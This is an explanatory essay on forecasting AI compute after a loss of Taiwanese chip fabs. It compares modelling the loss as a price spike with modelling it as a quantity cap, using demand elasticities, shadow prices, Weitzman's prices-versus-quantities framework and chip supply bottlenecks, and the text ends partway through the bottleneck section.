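# Modeling a fab loss as a price spike or a hard quantity cap on AI chips

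## How AI forecasts turn spending into chips

Most forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability estimate how much compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, the largest developers will have each year. Forecasters measure compute in FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as one addition or multiplication) or in chips of a standard type. They usually estimate it by dividing the developers' likely spending by the price of compute. This works as long as more money buys more chips. It may stop working after a fab loss, the sudden removal of a large share of the world's capacity to make advanced chips (a "fab" is a chip factory). Much of that capacity is in Taiwan, where a war, a blockade or a large earthquake could cause such a loss.

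Forecasters focused on compute because it grew fast and they could measure it. According to *AI and Compute*, a report from CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, the compute used to train breakthrough models doubled about every two years before 2012, in line with Moore's law. Then AlexNet, an image-recognition system, made deep learning popular, and between 2012 and 2018 compute doubled every 3.4 months, or more than tenfold a year. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. By mid-2025 the largest training run that outsiders could estimate, for xAI's Grok 3, had taken about 4 × 10^26. Models became more capable as compute grew. Forecasters can also track compute through chip sales, electricity use and company accounts, which they can't do with new ideas.

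### Dollars times FLOP per dollar

The simplest forecast of a future training run starts from a budget:

training compute (FLOP) = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

The second term is price-performance, or how much compute one dollar buys. It depends on the chip's speed, its price, how long the developer runs it, and how much of its rated speed the software uses.

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimate how much computation the United States could buy if it spent the same share of GDP on AI as it spent on NASA at the height of the Apollo programme. That share is 0.8%, or about $244 billion a year, and they assume it lasts three years. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, delivers about 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second for each dollar of its price, or roughly $45,000 a chip. Berg and Ho let that figure improve by 30% a year and set aside a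 fifth of the money for things other than hardware. They then run the chips for 100 days at 40% of rated speed and count each 16-bit operation as two 8-bit ones. The result is 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 5,700 times their figure for GPT-4.

The best-known forecast of this kind is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. People call it "biological anchors" after its first half, which estimates the compute needed to train a transformative AI system by comparison with the human brain, a human lifetime of learning and all of evolution. The second half estimates when a developer could afford that much compute. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a long essay on the report's treatment of hardware, explains the method. Cotra draws one curve for compute per dollar, one for willingness to spend and one for algorithmic progress (better methods need fewer FLOP for the same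 result). Each curve rises exponentially and then flattens, and she multiplies the three.

Cotra forecasts that FLOP per dollar will double every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold gain by 2100. She estimates a 144-fold gain over roughly the first twenty years by multiplying separate factors. Better transistors contribute a factor of 3 and chips designed for deep learning a factor of 6. Three further factors of 2 come as the industry matures, spreads its research costs over longer production runs and gains from scale.

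Cotra's spending assumptions are easiest to follow in Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which quotes her report page by page. She starts from a $1 billion training run in 2025. The big technology companies each held $50 to 100 billion in cash and could borrow against market values about ten times that, so she guessed that by 2040 one of them could put hundreds of billions into a single AI project. The final training run might take between a tenth and half of the project's cost, which led her to a $100 billion run in 2040. Spending that rises a hundredfold in fifteen years doubles every 2.3 years; Cotra rounds this to two in her text and uses 2.5 in her model. In the long run she caps spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy and lets it grow with that economy at 3% a year.

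In a 2022 update, Cotra put price-performance in 2025 at 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, so a billion dollars buys 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP. By 2040, after six doublings, a dollar buys 64 times as much, and the developer spends 100 times as many dollars. The training run then uses about 2.4 × 10^31 FLOP, ignoring the flattening of the curves. Spending contributes slightly more to this growth than technology does, and the calculation never uses a number of chips.

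Parts of these forecasts are now out of date. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, draws on John Crox's 2025 check of Tom Davidson's successor model, which used figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI compute. Cotra's and Davidson's estimates of willingness to spend and FLOP per dollar were close, but they ignored the lengthening of training runs and assumed that algorithms improve by 30% a year, while Epoch estimates 200%. In the updated figures, compute for the largest runs grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, and effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, grows by a factor of 10.7. The older models had effective compute growing by a factor of 3.6 a year, which matches the updated figure for the largest runs only by coincidence. With Epoch's numbers, Davidson's model gives 2030 for artificial general intelligence,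 compared with his original median of 2043.

Forecasters who expected less spending did worse. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament, the XPT, whose participants included 80 "superforecasters", people with a strong forecasting record. Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model, including a price of compute that halves every 4.1 years and spending that doubles every 8.4 years. This moved the model's median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090, mostly because of those two inputs. The superforecasters' figure for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024, $35 million, was already too low by 2023.

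Forecasts now use different numbers but the same method. Epoch AI still uses investment in the largest training run as an input when it projects how many large models developers will release up to 2030.

### Counting silicon instead

A forecaster can reach the same quantity of FLOP without starting from a budget:

training compute = performance per area of chip × area of chip produced × share used for the run × time

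The first two terms describe what factories produce in a year. The third is one developer's share of that output, and the fourth is how long the run lasts.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took this route in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, its scenario of very fast AI progress. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, counts in H100-equivalents, a unit that converts different AI chips into the number of H100s that would do the same work. Dean puts the world's stock at 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 and expects 100 million by the end of 2027, growth of about 2.25 times a year. He splits that into chip efficiency, at 1.35 times a year, and chip production, at 1.65 times. His yearly figures show how the two combine:

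| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip area produced (millions of H100-sized chips) | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Performance per area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Year's output (millions of H100-equivalents) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Total available (millions of H100-equivalents) | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |

Dean extrapolates the efficiency rate from a historical trend and checks it against Nvidia's published and rumoured plans. He bases the production rate on packaging and memory, the two manufacturing steps he considers most constrained. He expects raw capacity in each to double every year, then divides by 1.2 because each generation of chips is harder to make, which leaves growth of about 1.65 times a year. He also forecasts that the cost of owning one H100-equivalent will fall from $40,000 in 2024 to $15,000 in 2027, but he does not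 use that cost to calculate the number of chips.

To estimate the compute of the training run that lasts from July 2025 to February 2026, Dean starts from a world total of 18 million H100-equivalents. He assumes that the leading company has 9% of them and uses 40% of its share for training, which comes to about 650,000 H100-equivalents. Each is rated at 10^15 FLOP per second, so running them for eight months at 30% of rated speed gives about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, the figure in his table.

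Dean forecast 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates from sales and company disclosures that the cumulative total had passed 15 million, a figure that The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates to January 8, 2026. Since Epoch's number is a floor, Dean was either about right or somewhat high. His growth forecast looks too low. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025 and that new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024, while Dean's figures have both roughly doubling. If Epoch's estimates of the total and its growth both hold, the stock at the start of 2025 was smaller than Dean thought and then grew faster.

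Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. Dean's figure for the end of 2024 was 460,000, and he put a typical leading company's average for 2025 at 1 million, close to the 1.04 million midpoint of Epoch's two figures. Agreement that close is partly luck, since Epoch's estimates have wide error bars.

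Other forecasts have built on the April 2025 edition, including Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which projects compute by world region. A preview copy of that forecast mentions an updated AI Futures projection, due in a scenario called *AI 2030*.

### The price that stays put

Both identities hold for any past year, because the dollars spent and the silicon produced have to account for the same chips. But anyone who uses the first identity to forecast assumes, usually without saying so, that the price of compute does not depend on how much everyone buys. Cotra's price curve, for example, falls at the same rate whether developers spend a billion dollars or a hundred billion.

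The premise is harmless for a small buyer, since a university that orders fifty chips pays the going rate and leaves it unchanged. But Dean expects the two or three largest AI developers to each use 15 to 20% of the world's compute by the end of 2027, and a company that size cannot double its order unless other buyers get fewer chips or factories make more. Berg and Ho list "substantial price effects from increased compute demand" among the difficulties they passed over, and they add that a war over Taiwan would make it less likely that Nvidia could supply all the hardware the project needs.

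Their estimate is still reasonable because of a cross-check that has little to do with the identity. They extrapolate Nvidia's sales to American customers, which gives 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 at about the same annual cost. Their hypothetical project would therefore buy roughly the chips that Nvidia was already on course to sell in the United States. If the budget doubled, the first identity would give twice the compute without accounting for where another 27 million H100-equivalents would come from.

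The premise also caused little error in the years when forecasters were testing it, because chipmakers had idle lines to fill and were adding new ones, so more spending could buy more chips. Dean estimates that in 2023 AI chips used at most 3% of the most advanced wafer lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them. Packaging and memory lines reportedly grew 2.5 times between 2023 and 2024. Some economic models of AI, such as GATE, do make fast expansion cost extra.

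### How an AI chip is made, and where

An AI chip such as the H100 is assembled from several parts, and making one takes three main steps. The first is making the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. A fab prints the die's circuits onto silicon wafers using one of the most advanced processes available, which for Nvidia's recent chips means TSMC's N5 and N3 families.

The second is high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Ordinary memory cannot supply data to the logic die fast enough for AI workloads, so memory makers stack eight, twelve or more memory chips and connect them vertically. SK Hynix of South Korea developed the technique and leads the market, followed by Samsung and the American company Micron.

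The third step, advanced packaging, joins the logic die and the memory stacks with connections dense enough to carry the data between them. TSMC does most of this work too, using its CoWoS technology. Every finished chip needs all three steps, so a shortage at any of them limits how many chips can be finished.

The figures for Taiwan's share of chip production are most reliable for logic chips. In a February 2026 report on possible conflicts in the Taiwan Strait, Bloomberg Economics used 2024 capacity data to put the island's share at 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips and 31% of less advanced ones. TSMC alone earns 70% of the revenue of the world's foundries, the companies that make chips to other firms' designs. The 62% covers phone and computer processors as well as AI chips. AI chips probably depend more heavily on Taiwan, since Dean puts TSMC's share of its part of the AI supply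 chain at about 90%. Bloomberg expects advanced production to expand in the United States and Europe, so TSMC's share and Taiwan's should diverge over the rest of the decade.

Memory is the step that depends least on Taiwan. SK Hynix, which Dean estimates has about 60% of the HBM market, has its main plants in South Korea. That helps if an earthquake strikes Taiwan but much less in a war, because Bloomberg's war scenario also includes damage to port capacity in South Korea and Japan. Packaging is the hardest step to quantify. TSMC has kept most of its packaging in Taiwan, and Bloomberg lists lost access to Taiwanese packaging and materials among the things that would cut chip production in other countries during a war. Logic dies made in Arizona are of limited use if they have to go to Taiwan for assembly.

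### Two places to enter the loss

Several people have estimated how long a war over Taiwan would delay advanced AI. Anyone making such an estimate has to change some term in one of the two identities.

One way to model a fab loss is to raise the price of chips. One XPT team did this in 2022 when it wrote that war, "especially over Taiwan", could raise the price of compute or slow its improvement. The tournament had asked about the lowest price of a unit of computing speed, so it was natural to express the effect of a war as a price. In the first identity, the forecaster divides FLOP per dollar by some factor and leaves the spending forecast unchanged. If chips cost three times as much, Berg and Ho's $244 billion a year buys 4 × 10^28 FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10^29. In this price-spike model, buyers can still get any number of chips at the higher price.

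The other way is a quantity cap, which fixes the number of chips available each year, whatever buyers offer for them. Bloomberg Economics does this for the wider economy in its blockade scenario, where the world loses Taiwan's chips and output of advanced electronics falls by 60%, in line with the missing supply. In the second identity, the forecaster cuts the area of chip produced. If AI chips lost the same 62% as advanced logic in general, the 16 million H100-sized chips in Dean's table for 2026 would fall to about 6 million, and the year's output would fall from 25 million H100-equivalents to about 10 million.

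## What a price spike and a quantity cap each assume, and when they agree

A supply curve shows how many units of a good sellers provide at each price, with price on the vertical axis and quantity on the horizontal axis. The price spike and the quantity cap are supply curves for AI chips with different shapes, and most of their disagreement comes from that difference.

### Two supply curves

Forecasters who divide dollars by a given chip price implicitly assume a flat supply curve, meaning buyers can get any number of chips at that price. The price-spike model keeps the curve flat but shifts it up. If the price rises from 1 to 2.5, buyers can still get any number of chips at 2.5 each.

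Under a quantity cap, the supply curve is flat at the cost of production until it reaches the number of chips the surviving fabs can make in a year, where it becomes vertical. On the vertical part, the supply elasticity, the percentage rise in chips produced when the price rises by one percent, is zero. A buyer who offers ten times the price may get a chip that someone else wanted, but the industry makes no more chips.

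To model the loss as a price spike, a forecaster has to estimate one price, which depends on how badly buyers want chips and how much money they have. A cap instead requires estimating one quantity, based on which factories are still running and what they can make. The quantity is probably easier to estimate in advance, since people know where the factories are.

The flat line describes a small buyer well. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, prices an H100 at about $30,000. That buys roughly 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, or 10^18 FLOP a year per dollar, and anyone buying a few chips can rely on that rate. But for the world's total investment, GATE's cost per unit of compute rises steeply with spending, because the semiconductor supply chain is slow to expand.

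A flat line at a higher price could still be right for the whole market if the loss made chips more expensive to produce but left room to make more. For example, if chipmakers had to move to factories with idle lines where each wafer cost twice as much, buyers could have as many chips as they paid for. The cap fits if the surviving factories already run at full capacity and nobody can add to it within the year. Real supply lies between these cases, since it expands over time at rising cost.

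### Forty units instead of a hundred

In a small example, the world's buyers together get 100 units of new AI compute a year before the fab loss, at a price of 1 per unit, so they spend 100. The loss removes 60 units and leaves 40, which is roughly what would happen if AI chips lost the 62% of capacity that Bloomberg Economics places in Taiwan. If the 100 units stand for the 25 million H100-equivalents that Dean expected for 2026, one unit is 250,000 H100-equivalents. Chips already in data centres keep working, so total compute in use does not fall by 60%.

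Under a cap, the price has to rise until buyers want only 40 units. Economists call this the market-clearing price. To find it, a forecaster needs the demand elasticity, the percentage fall in chips wanted when the price rises by one percent. If that elasticity is a constant *e*, then

units wanted = 100 × price^(−e)

Setting the left side to 40 and solving gives

price = 0.4^(−1/e)

Total spending is 40 times this price. Three values of *e* give quite different markets:

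| Demand elasticity (*e*) | Market-clearing price (old price = 1) | Total spending (old spending = 1) | Units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.58 | 0.63 | 40 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 40 |

With an elasticity of 2, many buyers give up as chips get more expensive, and a 58% price rise is enough to cut demand by 60%. With an elasticity of 0.5, buyers find it hard to do without chips and bid the price up to more than six times its old level, so they spend two and a half times as much in total for 40% of the chips. Total spending rises if the elasticity is below 1, falls if it is above 1, and stays the same at 1, where the rise in price exactly offsets the fall in quantity.

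If the old price of 1 just covered production cost, everything above 1 is scarcity rent, the part of a price that exceeds production cost because supply is short. With an elasticity of 1, the rent is 1.5 per unit, and of the 100 that buyers spend, 60 is rent and 40 covers production.

### Why a fixed budget hides the difference

Suppose buyers spend 100 on chips whatever the price. They buy 100 divided by the price, so their demand has an elasticity of exactly 1. If a forecaster models the fab loss as a price rise from 1 to 2.5, buyers get 100 / 2.5 = 40 units. If the forecaster instead caps the quantity at 40 units, the price settles at 100 / 40 = 2.5. Both models give the same price, quantity and spending.

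Money-led forecasts have this assumption built in. They contain a budget and a price but no demand curve, so changing the price while keeping the budget fixed implies an elasticity of 1, even if the forecaster didn't intend it. On that assumption, a forecaster can convert any loss of output into a price. If 38% of output survives, the matching price is 1 / 0.38, or about 2.6 times the old one. The threefold price applied earlier to Berg and Ho's $244 billion a year corresponds to losing two-thirds of output.

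Other elasticities also have a matching spike, such as the 1.58 and 6.25 listed in the table, but the forecaster has to know the elasticity to find it. If the true elasticity is 0.5, a spike of 2.5 implies that buyers take 63 units, which is more than the factories can make. If it is 2, the same spike cuts demand to 16 units and leaves more than half of the surviving output unsold.

The price also has to be paired with the right budget. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that chips will cost 6.25, but divides the old budget of 100 by that price. The result is 16 units, but the factories make 40 and buyers take all of them. A price of 6.25 can last only if buyers raise their spending to 250, which is the budget the forecaster should have used.

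### What happens when spending grows

If the total budget doubles from 100 to 200 while the fab loss stays the same, buyers in the price-spike model get 200 / 2.5 = 80 units. Under the cap they still get 40 units, and the price rises to 5. The extra 40 units in the spike model would have to come from the lost fabs.

The identity behind money-led forecasts, compute = dollars × FLOP per dollar, still holds under the cap, but its two terms are no longer independent. The price per unit is total spending divided by 40, so when spending doubles, the price doubles, FLOP per dollar halves, and compute stays the same. Under a cap, price-performance depends on total spending as well as technology, which a forecaster misses by extrapolating from years when chips were plentiful.

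Under a cap, total compute therefore doesn't depend on growth in spending, one of the main inputs on which forecasters disagree. Cotra's model has spending double every 2.5 years, while the superforecasters in the XPT tournament had it double every 8.4 years. Those rates were for a single training run, but suppose total spending grew at the same rates for five years after the loss. With a price stuck at 2.5, compute would reach 160 units a year at Cotra's rate and about 60 at the superforecasters' rate. With a cap of 40 units, it would be 40 at either rate, and spending growth would affect only the price, which would be 10 at Cotra's rate and 3.8 at the superforecasters'.

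If the cap limits only the number of chips, new compute can still grow as chips improve. At Dean's growth rates, a cap that holds production at 40 removes the yearly growth factor of 1.65 from chip production but keeps the factor of 1.35 from chip efficiency, provided the surviving fabs can make the new designs. New compute would then grow from 40 units to 54 in the next year and 73 in the year after. Without the loss, it would have grown from 100 to almost 500 in those two years. Algorithmic progress continues under either model, although it might slow if researchers have fewer chips for experiments.

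One developer could still outbid another for a larger share of the 40. But while a cap applied, the hundredfold growth in spending that Cotra expected for the largest training run could enlarge that run only by taking chips from other users.

The two models also differ when budgets shrink. A war that cut off Taiwan's chips might cause a recession and make it hard for AI companies to raise money. If total spending fell to 30, a forecaster using the 2.5 price would predict 12 units. Under the cap, buyers could get 30 units at the old price of 1, since the factories can make 40. A price spike chosen to match the cap at one level of demand can therefore predict too many or too few chips when demand changes.

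### When the listed price does not move

So far the price has been free to rise until the market clears, but actual chip prices might not be. Sellers may have long-term contracts with their largest customers, and a government might forbid price rises in an emergency. If Nvidia kept selling at 1 after the loss, it would sell 40 units and total spending would fall to 40, with no price spike.

Economists associate this kind of shortage with prices that are slow to change, or sticky. Holden (2025), in *Rationing Under Sticky Prices*, starts from the stockouts and delivery delays that followed the Covid pandemic, the blockage of the Suez Canal and the war in Ukraine. He argues that when prices are flexible, firms pass higher production costs on to buyers and goods remain available. Firms turn to stockouts and delays only when their prices are sticky, to avoid selling some units for less than they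 cost to make. A forecaster who watched only listed prices could then see an unchanged price and miss the fab loss.

The missing information is the shadow price, which is what one more chip would be worth to a buyer who cannot get it, whatever the listed price. The standard way of calculating it comes from *The theory of household behaviour under rationing* (Neary and Roberts, 1980), which studies households that receive a fixed ration of some good and spend the rest of their income freely. It calls the shadow price the "virtual price". *Rationnement dans les systèmes de demande* (Barten and Bettendorf, 1995) defines this as the price at which an unrationed consumer would choose the rationed amount.

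The method lets an economist apply an ordinary demand curve, which assumes people can buy as much as they want, to a rationed household. The economist replaces the rationed good's official price with its virtual price, then adds to the household's income the difference between the two prices multiplied by the size of the ration. Without that addition, the household would look poorer than it is, because it never pays the virtual price.

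AI developers can take the household's place. Suppose that together they have 200 to spend and, when they can buy as much as they like, always divide it evenly between compute and everything else, such as staff, data and electricity. Before the loss they buy 100 units of compute at a price of 1 and spend 100 on other things. After the loss they get 40 units, still at 1, and have 160 left for other things. Call the virtual price *v*. At that price, with income adjusted, they must want to spend half their money on exactly 40 units:

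40*v* = ½ × [200 + 40 × (*v* − 1)]

The solution is *v* = 4. Developers pay 1 for each unit and would give 4 for one more.

If the sellers had let the price rise, it would have settled at 2.5, and the shadow price would also have been 2.5, because anyone willing to pay more could buy a chip. The shadow price is higher under rationing because developers keep the 60 they would have paid in scarcity rent. They spend it on staff, data and electricity, and having more of these makes extra compute more valuable to them. If their total budget doubles to 400 and the number of units stays at 40, the same calculation gives a shadow price of 9.

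Neary and Roberts also covered large shortages. Earlier theory, by James Tobin and Hendrik Houthakker around 1950, applied only when the ration equaled what the household would have bought anyway, so it doesn't cover a loss of 60%.

*A Generalized Theory of Household Behavior under Rationing* (Podkaminer, 1984) objects to this method because virtual prices may not be unique. In its counterexample, both goods a household buys are rationed, and the equations have infinitely many solutions for some parameter values and no positive solution for others. The objection matters little in the chip example, because developers can still spend freely on staff and electricity and the equation for *v* has one solution. It would matter more in a war economy that rationed nearly everything developers buy.

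Podkaminer also objects that Neary and Roberts treat the ration as an amount the household must consume, while real households can usually buy less. He therefore models a ration as an upper limit. A quantity cap on chips should be written the same way, as "at most 40 units", so that it has no effect when developers want fewer than 40.

### Weitzman's planner as an analogy

The classic comparison of prices and quantities, Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), addresses a different problem, which is how to regulate producers. A planner wants them to make the right amount of some good, such as clean air, and can either order a quantity or announce a price and let producers choose how much to make. An amount *q* brings benefits B(*q*) and costs C(*q*), and the best amount is the one at which an extra unit adds as much benefit as cost. If the planner knows both curves, ordering that amount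 has the same result as announcing the matching price, just as a cap of 40 and a price of 2.5 have the same result when everyone knows that the budget is 100.

The methods come apart when the planner is unsure about costs and cannot revise the order quickly. If the planner has announced a price, producers who discover that their costs are high will make less, and the mistake shows up in the quantity. If the planner has ordered a quantity, producers deliver it and the mistake shows up in what the last unit costs. Weitzman measures the advantage of prices over quantities by

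Δ ≈ σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

Here σ² is the variance of the planner's error about marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. C″ is the slope of the marginal cost curve, and B″ is the slope of the marginal benefit curve, which is negative because each extra unit is worth less than the one before. If σ² is zero, the planner knows costs exactly and Δ is zero, so neither method has an advantage. Otherwise, prices do better when the marginal cost curve is steeper than the marginal benefit curve, and quantities do better when it is flatter.

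Weitzman's comparison is only an analogy for a fab loss. Nobody is choosing how to regulate chip production, and his Δ measures gains to society, so it doesn't show which model is more accurate. In both settings, though, fixing one variable shifts the error to the other. Suppose the total budget after the loss is equally likely to be 50 or 150. A forecaster who holds the price at 2.5 predicts either 20 units or 60, which is more than the surviving factories could make. One who holds the quantity at 40 predicts a price of either 1.25 or 3.75. Both expect 40 units on average.

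In Weitzman's formula, the planner's uncertainty about benefits cancels out because producers respond only to prices and their own costs. In the price-spike model, buyers rather than producers respond to the price, so uncertainty about demand makes the quantity uncertain.

In one of Weitzman's extreme cases, producers have fixed capacity, and marginal cost rises so steeply that setting a price and ordering a quantity yield almost the same output. The surviving fabs would be in that position, and would supply 40 units whether offered 2.5 or 5 per unit. In the other case, marginal cost is nearly flat, and a small mistake in the price leads to far too much or far too little output. A price spike assumes a flat supply curve, which is why purchases could grow to 80 units when the budget doubled.

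Weitzman also describes a case where a flat line would be right. An organisation that can instantly buy any amount of a good from outside at a given price values extra units at that price. A single country cut off from its usual chip supplier might be in that position if it could import through another country at a markup, but the world as a whole has no outside supplier.

### How strongly buyers respond to price

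The market-clearing price depends on the elasticity of demand, and the available estimates for AI come from conditions without a severe chip shortage. Weitzman gives a reason to expect low elasticity at first. In his example, a manufacturer with too few specialised ball bearings loses much more than the value of the bearings, because machines and materials further along the production line stand idle. A half-finished data centre with a power contract and no chips is in a similar position. He adds that buyers find substitutes over longer periods.

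The closest measurements come from the market for language models, where customers pay by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers send requests to hundreds of models. Several companies often host the same open-source model at different prices. The paper compares each host's price with the number of tokens it sells per day, using 32,539 daily observations.

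Their simplest regression, which adjusts only for the date and each host's measured performance, gives an elasticity of 0.55. This understates the effect of price because better models both cost more and attract more use. Comparing each model only with itself raises the estimate to 1.08. Their preferred version also adjusts for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity. It gives 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 1.5. In the 40-unit example, the two ends of that interval correspond to prices of about 3.9 and 1.8.

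The estimate reflects customers' ability to move to another host with the same model when one host raises its price, though. After a fab loss, every host would face more expensive chips, so customers would have no cheaper host to move to. Demirer and colleagues make a similar point and conclude that the elasticity of the market as a whole is "substantially smaller". Their 1.11 is best read as a high estimate of buyers' short-run response. If the market-wide elasticity were 0.5, the price would have to reach 6.25 instead of 2.3 to clear the market.

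The estimates have other problems. OpenRouter's software chooses the host for many requests, partly on price, so some of the measured response may come from the software and not from customers. The data cover only open-source models, and OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately young technology firms. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of all language-model use. They also find that closed models account for 80% of the tokens despite costing about six times as much as open ones. This suggests that many customers care more about quality than price. Demirer and colleagues call their elasticities preliminary.

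Other studies have reached very different figures. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analyzed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and found that demand responds weakly to price overall, although some cheap models attract much heavier use. They work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and their data are observational, so differences between models could explain part of the pattern. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), which adds AI to a large energy model, assumes elasticities from 0.2 to 0.7 on the grounds that compute and electricity are a small part of what AI services are worth.

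Some theorists expect demand to be much more responsive. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) argues that when tokens get cheaper, firms buy more of them for the same tasks and also switch to more complex AI agents, which can push the total elasticity above 1. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), a paper on cryptocurrency mining that doubles as useful computation, likewise predicts an elasticity above 1 for AI inference (running trained models), because lower prices make new uses worthwhile.

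The debate about the Jevons paradox is over whether making a resource cheaper to use raises total consumption of it. Demirer and colleagues show that, in a competitive market, cheaper AI raises total spending only if the elasticity is above 1. A fab loss would raise prices instead, so AI companies would spend less on chips afterwards if the elasticity is above 1 and more if it is below 1. But the theories describe falling prices, and the response to a sudden increase could be smaller than the response to a gradual fall, because a firm that has rebuilt its business around AI agents may not go back to simpler software when the price rises.

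The elasticity of demand for chips differs from that for tokens because chips are only part of the cost of serving a token. If chips make up half of that cost and hosts cannot use fewer chips per token, a 1% rise in the price of chips raises the price of tokens by 0.5%. A token elasticity of 1.11 then becomes a chip elasticity of about 0.55. Hosts could instead respond by making their software more efficient or moving customers to smaller models, either of which would raise the chip elasticity. The OpenRouter estimates do not cover training, where developers buy chips in the hope of future revenue.

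Assuming a constant elasticity can be very misleading. At 0.2, the energy model's lowest value, removing 60% of supply would multiply the price by about 98 and total spending by 39. AI companies could not pay that, so buyers would have to become more sensitive to price as it climbed. For more moderate price rises, the short-run evidence leans towards an elasticity below 1, which would put the market-clearing price at more than 2.5 times its old level and raise total spending.

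### Counting the loss twice

A forecast that models the loss as a price of 2.5 already includes the missing 60 units, because buyers cut their purchases from 100 units to 40 at that price. If the forecaster then cuts the result by another 60% because Taiwan makes about 60% of the most advanced chips, the forecast falls to 16 units, as if the world had lost 84% of its output.

A forecaster can easily count the same shortage twice when the two adjustments happen in different parts of a model. They might lower FLOP per dollar in one place to reflect wartime prices, and slow spending growth in another because they expect companies will not find enough chips to buy. They can avoid this by entering the loss once, as either a quantity or a price, and calculating the other from it.

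A higher cost and a cap do belong together when they have separate causes. The surviving fabs might be able to make only 40 units and also have higher costs, for example because they pay more for materials during a war. In that case

compute = the smaller of (spending ÷ production cost) and the cap

If the production cost rises from 1 to 1.3 and buyers still spend 100, they could afford 77 units at cost, but the fabs make only 40. The price still settles at 2.5, and the scarcity rent shrinks from 1.5 per unit to 1.2. If the cost rises to 3, buyers can afford only 33 units, so the cap no longer matters. If their budget then doubles to 200, they could afford 67 units at cost, so the cap applies again and they get 40 units at a price of 5.

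## How far chip supply can respond, from weeks to years

Whether real supply behaves more like a quantity cap or a price spike depends mostly on how long ago the loss happened. In the first weeks, nobody can make extra chips at any price, but over several years companies can build new factories.

The 40-unit example can show what a middle value does. Suppose the surviving plants would make 40 units at the old price of 1 and more at higher prices, with a supply elasticity of *s*. Buyers spend a fixed budget. The price then settles where

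40 × price^*s* = budget ÷ price

| Supply elasticity (*s*) | Price at a budget of 100 | Units sold | Price at a budget of 200 | Units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (hard cap) | 2.5 | 40 | 5 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 1.84 | 54 | 2.92 | 68 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 63 | 2.24 | 89 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 74 | 1.71 | 117 |

Doubling the budget multiplies the number of chips by 2^(*s*/(1+*s*)), where *s* is the elasticity of supply. This multiplier is 1 under a cap and approaches 2, the price-spike answer, as *s* grows. An elasticity of 0.5 gives 1.26, which is closer to the cap's 1. A price spike also requires a higher cost of production. If plants could make any number of chips at the old cost, they would replace every lost chip and the price would return to 1.

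### Chips already made or installed

For the first few months, buyers can draw on chips that were already partly made. Epoch AI estimates that a fab makes a logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before shipment. If a disaster destroyed the fabs but spared the packaging plants, dies already made could keep shipments near normal for up to four months. If it destroyed both, about two months of chips would remain.

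In the 40-unit example, the lost plants supplied 60 units a year. Sixteen weeks of their output is 18 units and eight weeks is 9, so buyers would get about 58 or 49 units in the first year, and the full cap of 40 would apply only from the second year. In a war buyers would get fewer, because many of the unfinished chips would be in Taiwan.

The stock of chips in data centres is much larger than a few months of output, and its growth depends on how fast owners retire old chips. *GATE* assumes that 30% of the stock is lost each year, based on Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory whose 18,688 processors lasted 2.8 years on average before failing. Epoch estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was new. If a year's output is 100 units, that makes the stock 150. In an ordinary following year, 45 units would retire at *GATE*'s rate and 100 would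 arrive, bringing the stock to 205. If only 40 arrived, the stock would shrink to 145.

Owners could respond by keeping old chips running. If they cut retirements to 15% a year, the stock would grow to about 168 units without factories making any extra chips. That seems achievable, since some of the processors Oak Ridge installed in 2017 lasted more than three years. Owners also often retire working chips because better ones are available, which they would have less reason to do in a shortage.

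### The scarcest step sets the output

Since each AI chip needs logic, memory and packaging in proportions that its design fixes, output follows a bottleneck rule:

AI chips made = the smallest of (logic ÷ logic per chip), (memory ÷ memory per chip) and (packaging ÷ packaging per chip)

In this section, logic, memory and packaging capacity means the capacity chipmakers can get for AI chips at each of those steps. Adding capacity at any step except the scarcest produces no more chips.

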